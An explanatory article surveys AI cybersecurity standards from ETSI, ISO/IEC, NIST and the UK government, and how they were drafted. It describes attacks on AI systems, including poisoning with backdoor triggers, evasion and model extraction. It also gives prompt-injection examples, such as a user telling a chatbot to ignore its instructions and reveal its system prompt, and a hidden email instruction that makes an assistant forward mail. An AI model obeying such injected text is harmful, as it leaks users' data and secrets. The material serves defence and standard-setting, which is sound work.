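# Cybersecurity standards for AI systems from ETSI, ISO/IEC and national agencies

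## What AI security standards protect, and from which attacks

AI security is the part of cybersecurity that protects an AI system, its data and its model from attack. Standards bodies and governments now publish documents on how to practise it. The two most important are the European Standard EN 304 223, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), and ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on threats to AI systems, which ISO/IEC (2026) published on 14 October 2026. A "baseline" here means a minimum set of measures for every organisation in scope, whoever might attack it.

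These documents cover attacks on AI. They do not cover the harm that AI can do to others, such as when a criminal uses a model to break into a company. The UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* makes the same distinction. This 2024 consultation was about a voluntary code that later became the basis of the European Standard.

EU law designates ETSI, CEN and CENELEC as the European standards organisations. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly run ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27, the subcommittee for information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection. National cyber agencies, such as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), advise organisations on defending their computer systems.

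### What there is to attack

A bank's customer chatbot has several parts that an attacker can try to steal or tamper with. The model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model answers well on many examples. These examples are the training data, and they may include real conversations with customers. The bank also writes a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the model receives before each customer's message. An interface carries questions in and answers out, and the bank may connect tools that let the chatbot look up a balance or send an email.

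Ordinary security covers a good deal of this, because the chatbot runs on servers that need passwords, updates and backups like any others. It does not cover the model's behaviour, which the model learned from data instead of from instructions a programmer wrote. A programmer who finds a flaw in normal software can rewrite the faulty lines and leave the rest alone. This is not possible with a model because its behaviour is spread across the weights. The developer can retrain it on different data or put a filter around it, but neither step guarantees that the flaw has gone. ETSI allows for this by requiring developers to provide security updates and patches "where possible", and to have contingency plans for cases where they cannot.

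*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) explains why AI systems are hard to defend. Cryptographers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions, but no such proofs exist for the machine learning algorithms in wide use, so developers adopt defences because they seem to work, and stronger attacks then break them. Researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs in one study and thirteen published defences in another. The defences that have held up best tend to reduce accuracy or need more computing time. ETSI therefore warns that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" (security specialists call this residual risk) even after an organisation has applied its controls.

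### The main attacks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy AI 100-2, by Vassilev and colleagues, is also the closest thing the field has to a common dictionary. Its authors include staff of the American and British government AI institutes. AI 100-2 separates predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Within each, it sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, control and knowledge. An attack is "white-box" if the attacker has full knowledge of the model, and "black-box" if the attacker can do little more than send it queries.

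In data poisoning, an attacker adds malicious data to a training set, or alters data already there, to change how the model behaves. Spammers tried this on Gmail around 2016, sending millions of emails meant to mislead the filter so that later malicious messages would get through. Poisoning can also create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as a small white square in the corner of a picture.

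In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and crafts an input that it gets wrong, often with changes too small for a person to notice or care about. Researchers have made an image classifier misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. Real attackers usually use cruder methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some by people wearing masks or holding up pictures of somebody else. Researchers who reviewed 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had been unsure about found 100 evasion attempts, which relied on simple tricks such as cropping and blurring images.

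A model may also be worth copying. In model extraction, the attacker sends it many queries and uses the answers to work out its parameters or build an imitation. For example, a rival of the bank's supplier might ask the chatbot a few hundred thousand questions and train its own model on the replies. Vassilev and colleagues report that this method cannot produce an exact copy, but may produce a model that performs about as well.

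In weight theft, an attacker breaks into the systems that store a model's weights, perhaps with an employee's stolen password, and takes an exact copy. The thief can then study the model as a white-box attacker and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The NIST taxonomy has no separate entry for weight theft because Vassilev and colleagues cover only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, and leave break-ins to older cybersecurity taxonomies. The choice is reasonable, but anyone who uses the taxonomy as a checklist will miss the theft of what may be a developer's most valuable asset. IsecT's commentary *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026) uses "model stealing" more loosely, to cover theft of the model itself together with its training data and prompts.

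The next two attacks expose information about people in the training data. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a given record was in the training set. If the training set comes from a study of patients with a rare disease, finding someone's record in it reveals their diagnosis. The attack is possible because models tend to do better on examples they were trained on.

In model inversion, an attacker infers sensitive facts about the training data from a model's outputs. Someone with access to a face-recognition system might, for example, use its responses to build a picture that resembles a person in its training set. ETSI defines the term this broadly. Vassilev and colleagues use it only for reconstructing a typical member of a class, and have separate names for recovering an individual's record, guessing a missing attribute of a known person and learning the overall make-up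 of a data set. So two engineers who both report testing for model inversion may have run different tests.

Prompt injection is an attack specific to language models, which receive the operator's instructions and everyone else's text through the same channel and cannot reliably tell them apart. Attackers have exploited a similar flaw in databases for decades, using SQL injection. In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker. For example, a customer might get a bank's chatbot to print its system prompt by telling it to ignore its instructions. A jailbreak is a related attack in which the user persuades a model to produce content it is supposed to withhold.

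In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in something the system will read, such as a web page, a document or an email, rather than entering them directly. The user is often the victim. For example, a stranger might send an email with hidden text that tells an assistant with access to the mailbox to forward certain emails to an outside address. The assistant follows the instruction when the user asks for a summary of new emails. Researchers have also described a version that spreads like a worm, in which the message tells the assistant to send similar messages to everyone in the address book. An attacker can do more when the system has more tools, and no reliable fix exists.

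### Where the attacks fall in the life cycle

ETSI divides the life of an AI system into five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. It also maps them onto the stages in ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology, which are design and development, deployment, operation and monitoring, and retirement. Vassilev and colleagues use "deployment stage" for the whole period after training, while ETSI uses "deployment" for putting the system into service and counts daily use as maintenance. The table follows ETSI's usage.

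| Attack | What the attacker needs | Phase | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Control over some of the training data | Development, and maintenance if the model keeps learning | Correct behaviour, or any useful service at all |
| Evasion | Control over an input | Maintenance | Correct behaviour |
| Model extraction | Ability to send queries | Maintenance | Secrecy of the model |
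| Weight theft | A way into the systems that store the weights | Development to end of life | Secrecy of the model |
| Membership inference | Usually only queries | Maintenance | Privacy of people in the data |
| Model inversion | Usually only queries | Maintenance | Privacy of people in the data |
| Direct prompt injection | A user's access | Maintenance | Correct behaviour, secrets, limits on misuse |
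| Indirect prompt injection | Control over content the system reads | Maintenance | Correct behaviour, secrets, service |

Poisoning is hard to assign to a single stage of a model's life cycle. In the best-known real cases, attackers could poison models after release because the developers kept updating them with user input. For example, Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016, and the company took it down in less than a day.

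Designers decide how much damage later attacks can do, although no attack belongs to the design phase. If the bank's chatbot can read balances but not move money, a successful prompt injection cannot move money either. This restriction applies least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs. The end of life also matters, because a thief can still take a forgotten copy of a retired model, which contains whatever the model learned from its training data.

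### Kinds of document

The documents that deal with these attacks differ greatly in how binding they are. The state enforces laws such as the UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, which sets compulsory security requirements for consumer technology. A voluntary code states what a government expects but carries no penalty. Such a code can become the basis for a law, as a 2018 code for internet-connected consumer products did for that Act.

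Cyber agencies can issue guidance without a vote of any standards body. In November 2023 the NCSC and CISA published guidelines for secure AI system development, and agencies from 18 countries endorsed them. The UK based its draft code on those guidelines.

Standards go through a more formal process. ETSI's *Understanding standards* quotes the World Trade Organization's definition of a standard as a technical specification that a recognised body has approved for repeated use and "with which compliance is not mandatory". An ETSI Technical Report contains explanatory material, while a Technical Specification contains requirements and is used when people need the text quickly. The committee that drafts either document can approve it alone. A European Standard (EN) needs the approval of national standards organisations, which must then adopt it nationally. EN 304 223 began as a Technical Specification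 in April 2025 and completed the EN procedure that December. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. ETSI's industry specification groups, which are separate from its technical committees, issue Group Reports, which only provide information, and Group Specifications, which may set requirements.

An international standard, such as ISO/IEC 27090, comes from a body with worldwide membership and can take years to develop. SC 27 started work on ISO/IEC 27090 in 2022 and finished in 2026.

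A voluntary standard can still have legal effect. If a customer writes it into a contract, the supplier must comply with it. The EU can also cite a European Standard in its Official Journal in support of a particular law, which makes it a harmonised standard. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers.

### "Shall" and "should"

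In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, which an organisation must meet to conform, and "should" marks a recommendation, which it can decline and still conform. ETSI allows requirements only in its standards and specifications, so its drafters must keep "shall" out of reports and guides.

A single numbered provision of EN 304 223 can contain both *shall* and *should*. A developer that works with an outside provider *shall* carry out a due diligence assessment, and *should* ensure that the provider follows the standard. So the developer has to assess the provider, but can hire one that doesn't follow the standard and still claim conformity.

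An assessor can check only some of the requirements that the standard marks with "shall". Developers shall release cryptographic hashes for the model components they pass on to others. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, which lets a recipient tell whether anyone has altered it, and an assessor can easily check whether the developer has published one. Developers and operators shall also ensure that their systems can withstand adversarial attacks, but the standard doesn't specify which attacks or how often a system must withstand them. Given the record of broken defences, an assessor could confirm little more than that the developer had run sensible tests. Some provisions that are easy to check, meanwhile, are only recommendations. For example, documentation of training data *should* include at least the source and the date of collection, which anyone could verify in minutes.

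Guidance contains even less that can be checked. The stated purpose of ISO/IEC 27090 is to give organisations information that helps them better understand the consequences of threats to AI systems and how to detect and mitigate them. According to IsecT, it has about a page of description and advice on each threat. An engineer may well learn more from such a page than from a one-line requirement, but it gives a buyer little evidence that a supplier's chatbot is secure, because the supplier can read the advice, reject most of it and truthfully report having taken it into account.

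## ETSI's Securing Artificial Intelligence group, from reports to a technical committee

ETSI announced an Industry Specification Group on Securing Artificial Intelligence (ISG SAI) on 1 October 2019. The founders included the telephone companies BT and Telefónica, the equipment maker Huawei, the consultancy Cadzow Communications and the UK's NCSC. ETSI (2019) explained that there was "no common understanding of what constitutes an attack on AI". It gave the group three aims: to protect AI systems from attack, to protect other systems from attackers who use AI, and to use AI as a defence. By January 2020, the group had a chair from BT and vice-chairs from the NCSC and Huawei (ETSI, 2020). Over the next four years it published mainly Group Reports.

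### The early reports

The first Group Report, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2020), came out in December 2020. It examines eight stages in the life of a machine learning model, from collecting data to upgrading a model in service, and identifies threats at each stage to confidentiality (keeping secrets), integrity (preventing unauthorised changes) and availability (keeping the system working). Cadzow's *A view from ETSI TC SAI* (2025) condenses the result into a table, in which training and deployment put all three properties at risk, while collecting and preparing data endanger only integrity. The table may cover only the risks that AI adds to the ordinary risks of computing, which would explain why it lists no threat to confidentiality during data collection, even though a thief could copy a hospital's records before any training begins.

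The Dutch research organisation TNO (2024) mapped defences onto the life cycle and pointed out that a defence at one stage can stop an attack aimed at another. For example, having several models vote on each answer makes the main model harder to steal and may also weaken evasion and poisoning attacks.

The group had planned two companion reports from the start. The threat ontology was meant to settle the vocabulary by defining the field's terms and the relations between them. It treats AI as a system to protect, a means of attack and a means of defence. The vocabulary is still not settled, since ETSI and NIST define model inversion differently.

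The data supply chain report covered the sources of training data. Developers often cannot get the data they want and use less suitable sources instead, which gives attackers a chance to tamper with the data. The group set out to review how developers obtain and share data, and what standards would need to include to protect its integrity and confidentiality in the process.

### Pairing attacks with defences

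ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Mitigation Strategy Report* (2021) is the early document most useful to engineers. It surveys published defences against five attacks and separates those that change the model from those that don't. An operator who bought a model may only be able to use the second kind.

| Attack | Defences that change the model | Defences that leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
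| Poisoning | Better data, removal of suspect data, blocking harmful updates in training | Combining the outputs of several models |
| Backdoor | Better data, removal of suspect data, finding triggers, repairing the model | Detecting backdoors, detecting or disabling triggers |
| Evasion | Preprocessing data, hardening the model, testing its robustness | Detecting altered inputs, restoring inputs or outputs |
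| Model stealing | Watermarks | Query limits, detecting theft, blurring outputs, fingerprints |
| Data extraction | Privacy protection in the data or in training | Query limits, less precise confidence scores |

ETSI gives particular attention to adversarial training, a defence against evasion. For example, the developer of a model that reads road signs takes a correctly labelled photograph of a stop sign and looks for a small change that makes the model misread it. To find one, the developer computes the gradient, which measures how the model's error would change if each pixel changed, and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error.

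The fast gradient sign method does this once. Projected gradient descent repeats it in small steps, moving the picture back whenever it goes beyond a fixed distance from the original, so that a person would still see a stop sign. The developer then adds the altered picture to the training set, labelled "stop sign", and trains the model on it.

ETSI found that models trained with projected gradient descent are fairly robust, even against attackers who know about the defence, probably because the method generalises many other attacks and so tends to find the most damaging examples. But training takes longer, and the models are still not robust enough for some applications.

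A developer can also try to prove that a model is robust. If *x* is the original picture and *ε* the largest change allowed, the proof has to show that no picture within distance *ε* of *x* makes the model change its answer. Exact methods work only on small networks. Approximate methods can handle networks of practical size, but they sometimes fail to certify a model that is robust. Even a valid proof covers only changes up to *ε*, and mathematical distance is a poor guide to what people notice. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign can fall well outside the limit without confusing drivers.

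Many of the defences in the survey had already failed by the time ETSI described them:

- **JPEG compression** can wipe out an attacker's small changes to an image, but researchers have made changes that survive it.
- **Gradient masking** hides the gradient from attackers, for instance by adding randomness. Attackers learned to estimate it.
- **Defensive distillation** trains a second model on the probabilities a first model produces, in place of plain labels. It works less well once attackers adapt to it.
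- **MagNet** detects altered inputs and nudges the rest back towards normal ones. It is less effective against an attack devised by the researchers Carlini and Wagner, and needs considerable computing power.
- **PRADA** looks for streams of queries that differ statistically from normal use. It caught every earlier extraction attack with no false alarms, but an attacker can get past it by imitating normal queries.
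- **Watermarks** help an owner recognise a copied model. They do not prevent the copying, and the owner may never find out if the thief keeps the copy private.

Most of these defences targeted a particular attack, so an attacker who knew about them could try a different one. ETSI argues that a breakable defence can still be good enough for some uses, because many attackers won't make the effort to adapt to it. Real attackers' reliance on masks and cropped images supports this view. The argument is less reassuring for the owner of a valuable model, whose attackers have the resources to adapt.

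The survey focuses on deep learning, with many examples from image classification, and its five attacks do not include prompt injection. It also covers weight theft fairly briefly. ETSI notes that an attacker might read a model's parameters from a device's memory or infer them from a side channel (a physical trace such as power consumption), and recommends conventional measures, including encryption and secure hardware.

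The group published a separate report on hardware. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform Security Framework* (2023) then covered the whole computing platform, describing components and mechanisms for protecting models and data in storage and in use.

It was still unclear how often the more sophisticated attacks occurred. ETSI's *Technical Committee (TC) Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI) Activity Report 2023* acknowledges that real-world examples were "less common" and that practical understanding of attack and defence was limited. In response, the group published a framework for multi-partner demonstrations.

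### Why the group became a committee

Each Group Report carries a disclaimer that it represents the views of the members who took part, and not necessarily those of ETSI's whole membership. An industry group also cannot turn its reports and specifications into a European Standard, because only a technical committee can draft one for ETSI to submit to the national standards organisations.

ETSI announced the change on 17 October 2023, and the new committee, TC SAI, first met that December. ETSI (2023) explained that its directives bar industry groups from working on standardisation requests, which the European Commission sends to the European standards organisations when it wants standards to support a law. The laws ETSI had in mind were the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2, a directive on the security of important organisations. In February, Mueck, Forbes and colleagues (2023) had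 written in *ETSI Activities in the field of Artificial Intelligence* that they expected the AI Act to involve all three European standards organisations. The group's members also believed that AI security standards would be needed for some time.

The request for standards to support the AI Act did not go to ETSI. In May 2025 Cadzow, who chairs the committee, told a workshop that ETSI "has not been invited" to address the Act, though he maintained that its documents were still valid for it. Becoming a technical committee still helped the group, because it could then take a specification based on the UK code through the national vote that produced EN 304 223.

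The committee also took over the old reports and gave them new numbers, mostly in the TR 104 series.

| Subject | Group Report | Committee document |
|---|---|---|
| Threat ontology | GR SAI 001 | TS 104 050 (March 2025) |
| Data supply chain | GR SAI 002 | TR 104 048 (January 2025) |
| Problem statement | GR SAI 004 | TR 104 221 (January 2025) |
| Mitigation strategy | GR SAI 005 | TR 104 222 (July 2024) |
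| Explicability and transparency | GR SAI 007 | TS 104 224 (by May 2025) |
| Computing platform | GR SAI 009 | TS 104 033 (May 2026) |
| Deepfakes | GR SAI 011 | TR 104 062 (July 2024) |

The later version of a report does not necessarily cover newer attacks. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* kept its 2021 clause structure in the 2024 edition. The status of the three documents that became Technical Specifications (TS) changed more, since a specification can contain requirements.

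### The committee's work in 2026

ETSI's *TC SAI* lists four areas of work: the three aims from 2019 and the effect of AI on society, including its safety. The committee's remit is therefore much wider than AI security, as its 2026 publications show.

ETSI's main specification for securing AI computing platforms is TS 104 033, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026). It applies to the machines that train and run models, in data centres or at the "edge", closer to users. ETSI divides a platform into three layers: the hardware, including specialised chips called accelerators; basic software such as the operating system; and the layer that supports AI applications.

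Some of the requirements would suit any server. Designers shall disable external physical interfaces, such as debugging ports, after manufacture. They shall prohibit remote access by accounts with full administrator rights, and provide secure boot, which checks that nobody has tampered with the startup software. Other requirements are specific to AI. The platform shall keep models and datasets confidential in storage and in transit, and process them in isolated environments. When several customers share an accelerator, none shall be able to use resources allocated to another. If an error or attack interrupts training, the platform shall be able to resume it from the point of failure.

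These measures would make weight theft harder, but several of the more demanding ones are only recommendations. The platform *should* offer decryption tied to a particular accelerator, which would stop a thief from reading an encrypted model on another machine. It *should* also detect attacks on running models, including attempts to copy them through queries. The text is inconsistent about protecting the integrity of model data. The overview lists this among the services that a platform *shall* support, but the detailed clause says only that it *should* support checking a model before using it, so an assessor would have to decide which to apply.

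ETSI also carries over its baseline for consumer internet-connected devices, EN 303 645, which has provisions on easy installation and on deleting user data. The baseline is poorly suited to data centres, and ETSI accepts that some provisions cannot apply directly.

**Incident reports.** Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents, but their databases use different formats and there is no common way to locate them. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) sets up a shared directory for them, called the AI Common Incident Expression framework. Each entry must give a version number and the type, name, address and contact details of a resource, such as a database or a specification. Anyone can keep a copy of the directory and add to it, an arrangement modelled on a decentralised system for listing software vulnerabilities.

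ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) provides the form for describing an incident. It follows the structure of the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, which has 29 criteria. ETSI hopes the specifications will help companies meet legal duties. Under the AI Act, for example, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 if somebody has died.

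Security incidents do not fit the scheme easily. ETSI uses the OECD's definition of an incident, which requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system lead to harm, such as an injury or a violation of rights. If a thief copies a model's weights and does nothing with them for a year, it is hard to say that any such harm has occurred. ETSI recognised while drafting that AI safety and AI security need different information, and it has planned a third part for security.

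The first part also looks unfinished. The initial version number is 1.0.0 in the main text and 1.0.1 in an annex, and the computer-readable format still has "tbd" in place of its identifiers. It also has a competitor, ISO/IEC 25870, which NIST says ISO/IEC is developing from the same OECD framework.

**Harm from generative AI.** ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Understanding and Preventing Harm from Generative AI* (TR 104 159, 2026) is a Technical Report and so contains no requirements. It covers deepfakes, misinformation, spam, malicious code and copyright, and surveys laws in jurisdictions including Brazil and Utah. Most of it concerns harm done with AI, but it also briefly describes prompt injection and includes a passage on data poisoning.

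Some artists poison training data with tools that alter the pixels of their pictures in ways people cannot see. A company that trains on the pictures without permission may end up with a model that gives unpredictable results. The toolmakers hope this will make companies respect copyright, but ETSI warns that others could use the same tools simply to disrupt a service. It suggests that developers use only data they own or have permission to use, which would keep out the altered pictures and resolve the artists' complaint. It also suggests comparing models trained on different subsets of the data to find suspect images, and testing with a small set of carefully labelled data kept out of training.

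### Pace and membership

The committee has been slow to produce new requirements. In December 2023 ETSI (2023) announced 11 work items for publication "in the next few months" and said the committee's first technical specification would be the computing platform document, which came out in May 2026. The document takes its threat analysis unchanged from the Group Report of February 2023, so designers are working from a list of threats drawn up within months of ChatGPT's release.

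Cadzow gives a more favourable figure of 16 publications in the committee's first 18 months, but all nine that he lists up to January 2025 began in the old industry group. The specification behind EN 304 223 overtook the platform document by about a year, partly because the UK government had already written and consulted on a code.

ETSI says that the committee brings together network operators, manufacturers, end users and governments, and that ETSI as a whole has more than 900 member organisations from over 60 countries. The committee's leadership has ties to the earlier industry group. Cadzow comes from one of the founding members, and Tieyan Li, whom the industry group appointed as a vice-chair from Huawei in 2020, is a vice-chair of the committee.

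ETSI (2023) wrote that its technical bodies "cannot be exclusive", because so many of its groups and their industries use AI or soon will. In early 2024, the committee also sought to work with the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and with JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC (ETSI, 2024). But the national bodies that approved EN 304 223 had no vote on the platform and incident specifications, which needed only the committee's approval.

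## The UK code of practice and the European standard made from it

EN 304 223 began as a voluntary code written by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT based the code on guidelines from cyber agencies, then took the text to ETSI. The process took just over two years and produced five documents.

| Date | Document | Publisher | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 November 2023 | Guidelines for secure AI system development | NCSC, CISA and partner agencies | Advice |
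| 15 May 2024 | Draft code of practice | DSIT | 12 principles, 73 provisions |
| 31 January 2025 | Code of practice | DSIT | 13 principles and a separate guide |
| April 2025 | TS 104 223 | ETSI | Technical Specification |
| 8 December 2025 (adopted) | EN 304 223 | ETSI | European Standard, 72 provisions |

### From guidelines to a draft code

The agencies wrote the 2023 guidelines mainly for companies that build AI systems on somebody else's model. These companies often access the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023), which also published the guidelines, urged managers and risk owners to read them too.

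DSIT turned this advice into duties. For example, the guidelines on threat modelling suggest considering what would happen to users and wider society if part of a system behaved unexpectedly. The draft code says that Developers and System Operators "shall" model the threats to their systems, and quotes the guidelines underneath as an explanation.

The UK government had commissioned research to support the code. In a survey of 350 businesses that used AI or were considering it, 47% had no security practices specific to AI and another 13% were unsure. Asked whether they expected AI companies to build in particular security features, 39% said no and 33% did not know. The government hoped that buyers would learn from a code what to ask for, so that AI companies could compete on security. A risk assessment found 22 examples of attacks, only a few of which had happened outside research.

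### The consultation

DSIT asked for comments from 15 May to 9 August 2024 and received 123 responses, 68% of them from organisations, according to its *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025). Of the 116 respondents who answered the main question, 80% supported the plan, 11% opposed it and 9% did not know. Support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%.

These figures count responses, so one academic has the same weight as a trade body with a thousand members. The main question combined two proposals, a UK code and a global standard developed at ETSI, so anyone who wanted only one had to explain that in a comment. Some opponents thought a new standard was unnecessary, while others wanted binding rules immediately.

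Respondents were less happy with the level of detail. Of the 107 who answered that question, 45% thought the draft had enough detail to improve security, 32% thought it did not and 23% did not know. DSIT called the 45% a majority, which is true only if the "don't know" answers are excluded. Even among those who said yes, the most common comment was a request for more detail.

DSIT responded by commissioning a guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the technology company Kainos. Although DSIT declined to add sub-provisions to the code because it did not want the code to be prescriptive, the revised code has several new ones, including one on encouraging employees to report risks.

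The consultation produced little evidence about costs. Of 65 organisations, 62% expected the code to have financial or other effects on them, but very few supplied figures. DSIT believes that good security costs less than a successful attack. The consultation provided no way to check this for a firm of ten people, though it may well be right for a large insurer.

### The case against a new code and the case for binding rules

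The most detailed public objection came from techUK (2024), a trade association with more than 1,000 member companies. Its members broadly supported the 12 principles, but most of those who contributed to its response saw no need for a new national code. They argued that AI is software and that companies already follow security standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, which has a catalogue of controls that standards bodies can extend. They said the government should encourage companies to apply those standards to AI, find the gaps and fill them through the usual revisions.

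techUK also thought the draft had the wrong form. A code of practice should contain recommendations, and this one contained requirements, which belong in a standard. Yet it lacked the definitions and practical detail of a standard, so it was not mature enough to become an international one. DSIT was drafting a separate code for software vendors at the same time, and although every AI system is also software, the two codes had almost nothing in common. One member doubted that the United States or China would accept a standard from a European organisation.

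The objection about overlap is partly right. Any software company should keep an inventory of its assets and have a plan for incidents, and the government also expected organisations to follow its software and governance codes, so an insurer would have three codes to reconcile. But an ordinary software standard has no reason to cover where training data came from or to require a buyer to repeat a model's evaluations, so somebody had to write those provisions. Adding them to existing international standards might have been tidier but would probably have taken longer.

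DSIT replied that it had chosen ETSI because industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. ETSI published its specification within three months of the code.

Some techUK members argued for binding rules. They doubted that a voluntary code had "enough teeth" to influence the organisations that most needed it, and said that companies had ignored some earlier voluntary schemes. They cited the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 as an example of regulation that had changed behaviour. The government's survey supports them, since a business that has never thought about AI security is unlikely to look for a voluntary code.

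The UK government had already said it wanted to understand the evidence better and build international agreement before regulating. After the consultation, DSIT also cited most respondents' support for its plan. This is a weak reason, because people can support a voluntary code as a first step and still want a law. In a later question about alternatives, 64% agreed with the government's analysis, but that question covered seven options at once, from regulation to an awareness campaign. DSIT kept regulation under consideration. Separately, the minister promised binding requirements for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI systems.

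### What changed on the way to ETSI

DSIT went ahead with the code despite industry objections but accepted many of industry's smaller requests. It replaced the term "Data Controller", which already has a meaning in data protection law, with "Data Custodian". It also dropped a requirement that Developers list attackers' possible motives, which a techUK member had called burdensome, and moved that material to the guide. Other changes affected what organisations have to do.

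| Subject | Draft code, May 2024 | EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|
| AI security training | Organisations *shall* review the content at least every six months | They *shall* review it "regularly" (5.1.1-1) |
| Recovery after an attack | Operators *shall* be able to restore a known good state | Operators *should* ensure this (5.2.1-3.1) |
| Hashes of model components | Developers *should* include them in documentation | Developers *shall* release them (5.2.4-1.2) |
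| Red teaming (testers attack the system as an adversary would) | Evaluations *should* include it | No mention |
| Limitations and likely failures | Developers *should* explain them to users | Operators *shall* explain them (5.3.1-2.1) |
| New functions in a model | Developers *shall* tell users and let them opt out | Operators *shall* tell users about security updates (5.3.1-2.2) |
| Logs | Operators *should* log all inputs and outputs | Operators *shall* log system and user actions (5.4.2-1) |

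In the draft, 43 of 73 provisions contained "shall", compared with 49 of 72 in the European Standard. The European Standard therefore has more requirements, but some are weaker. DSIT cut back the testing provisions because some respondents found them too prescriptive and there was no agreed international framework for red teaming. It also weakened the duty to restore a known good state, after a techUK member pointed out that an older version may be open to newer attacks and that an attacker might force a rollback to exploit this.

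The new thirteenth principle covers the end of a system's life. DSIT also added a provision on confidential training data and model weights, the only one in the standard that mentions weights.

ETSI (2025) published the specification in April, and the national vote that followed changed very little. The provisions on design, development and deployment are worded identically in the specification and the European Standard, EN 304 223. The standard's definition of End-users still refers to "the voluntary Code", a phrase left over from the British text. The Estonian edition took effect on 31 December 2025, three weeks after adoption.

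DSIT promised in its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) to update the code to mirror ETSI's text. A notice on Wired-Gov in January 2026 said this would happen soon, but in May 2026 DSIT's page still listed no change since publication.

### Three roles and an insurer's assistant

Suppose an insurer wants an AI assistant for its customer support staff. It pays a model company for access to a language model through an API. Its own engineers write the system prompt and connect the model to the support mailbox and the policy database. The assistant reads each customer email, looks up the policy and drafts a reply, which an employee checks and sends.

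ETSI gives duties to Developers, who create or adapt a model or system; System Operators, who deploy and maintain it; and Data Custodians, who control the data. One organisation can have several roles. The model company is a Developer. The insurer is both a System Operator and a Data Custodian for its emails and policy records.

It is less obvious whether the insurer is also a Developer, since it has not trained anything. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the later version of the guide that DSIT commissioned, works through four scenarios. In one, "Chatbot App", an organisation develops a chatbot on another company's model through an API. The insurer fits this description, so it should treat itself as a Developer of the assistant too.

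The support staff are End-users, a group that includes employees and consumers who use an AI system. It is less clear whether the customers are End-users, because they email an insurance company and may not know that an AI system reads the message. Insurers could reasonably disagree about whether these customers use the assistant.

The table counts provisions by phase. Four of them contain both "shall" and "should", and count as requirements here.

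| Phase | Principles | Provisions with "shall" | Provisions with only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1–4 | 18 | 8 |
| Development | 5–9 | 22 | 9 |
| Deployment | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11–12 | 3 | 5 |
| End of life | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 49 | 23 |

Maintenance is the only phase with more recommendations than requirements, although most attacks on AI systems happen while the systems are in use. The principles on human oversight, testing and monitoring also consist mostly of recommendations. ETSI is strictest about planning, record-keeping and suppliers.

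### Design

Under Principle 1, the insurer shall add AI security to its existing security training (5.1.1-1) and tailor it to people's jobs (5.1.1-1.1). Support staff might learn that an email can contain instructions meant for the assistant, while engineers learn secure coding for AI (5.1.1-2.2).

Under principle 2, the insurer shall first assess and document what it needs the system for, along with the security risks (5.1.2-1). ETSI suggests asking whether a simpler algorithm would be enough. If the insurer only wanted to sort emails by subject, a small classifier would be safer than a language model, because an attacker could do very little with it. A language model is easier to justify if the system has to draft replies.

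The insurer must also carry out due diligence on the model company (5.1.2-7). The guide recommends asking the company for evidence that it follows ETSI's specification. A large insurer may get an answer, but a small shop that buys the same access online probably has to rely on what the company publishes.

The most useful provision for this assistant is 5.1.2-6, which applies least privilege. The assistant shall have only the permissions on other systems that its function requires, and the insurer shall assess the risks of those permissions. The assistant needs to read the policy of the customer who wrote in, but not to search other customers' policies, change an address or pay a claim. These limits still work when an attacker manipulates the model, because the database enforces them. ETSI recommends checking what would happen if the system used its connections in the wrong order or for the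 wrong purpose, and asking a security specialist what harm those connections could do.

Under Principle 3, Developers and Operators shall analyse threats to their systems, and their threat modelling *should* cover data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference (5.1.3-1). Developers shall also manage the risks of functions that a system doesn't need (5.1.3-1.2). If the assistant handles only text but its model can also interpret images, the guide recommends blocking the image function, which removes one way to attack it.

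Human oversight, the subject of principle 4, is mostly optional. Developers and Operators *should* make it possible for people to oversee the system (5.1.4-1). The only requirement is that they shall design and maintain technical measures to support oversight, and it applies only if oversight is a risk control (5.1.4-3). The insurer relies on staff to check each draft, so it has to meet this requirement, for example by showing the original email and the policy next to the draft. A rival whose assistant sends replies unchecked would not have this duty, although its system is riskier.

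### Development

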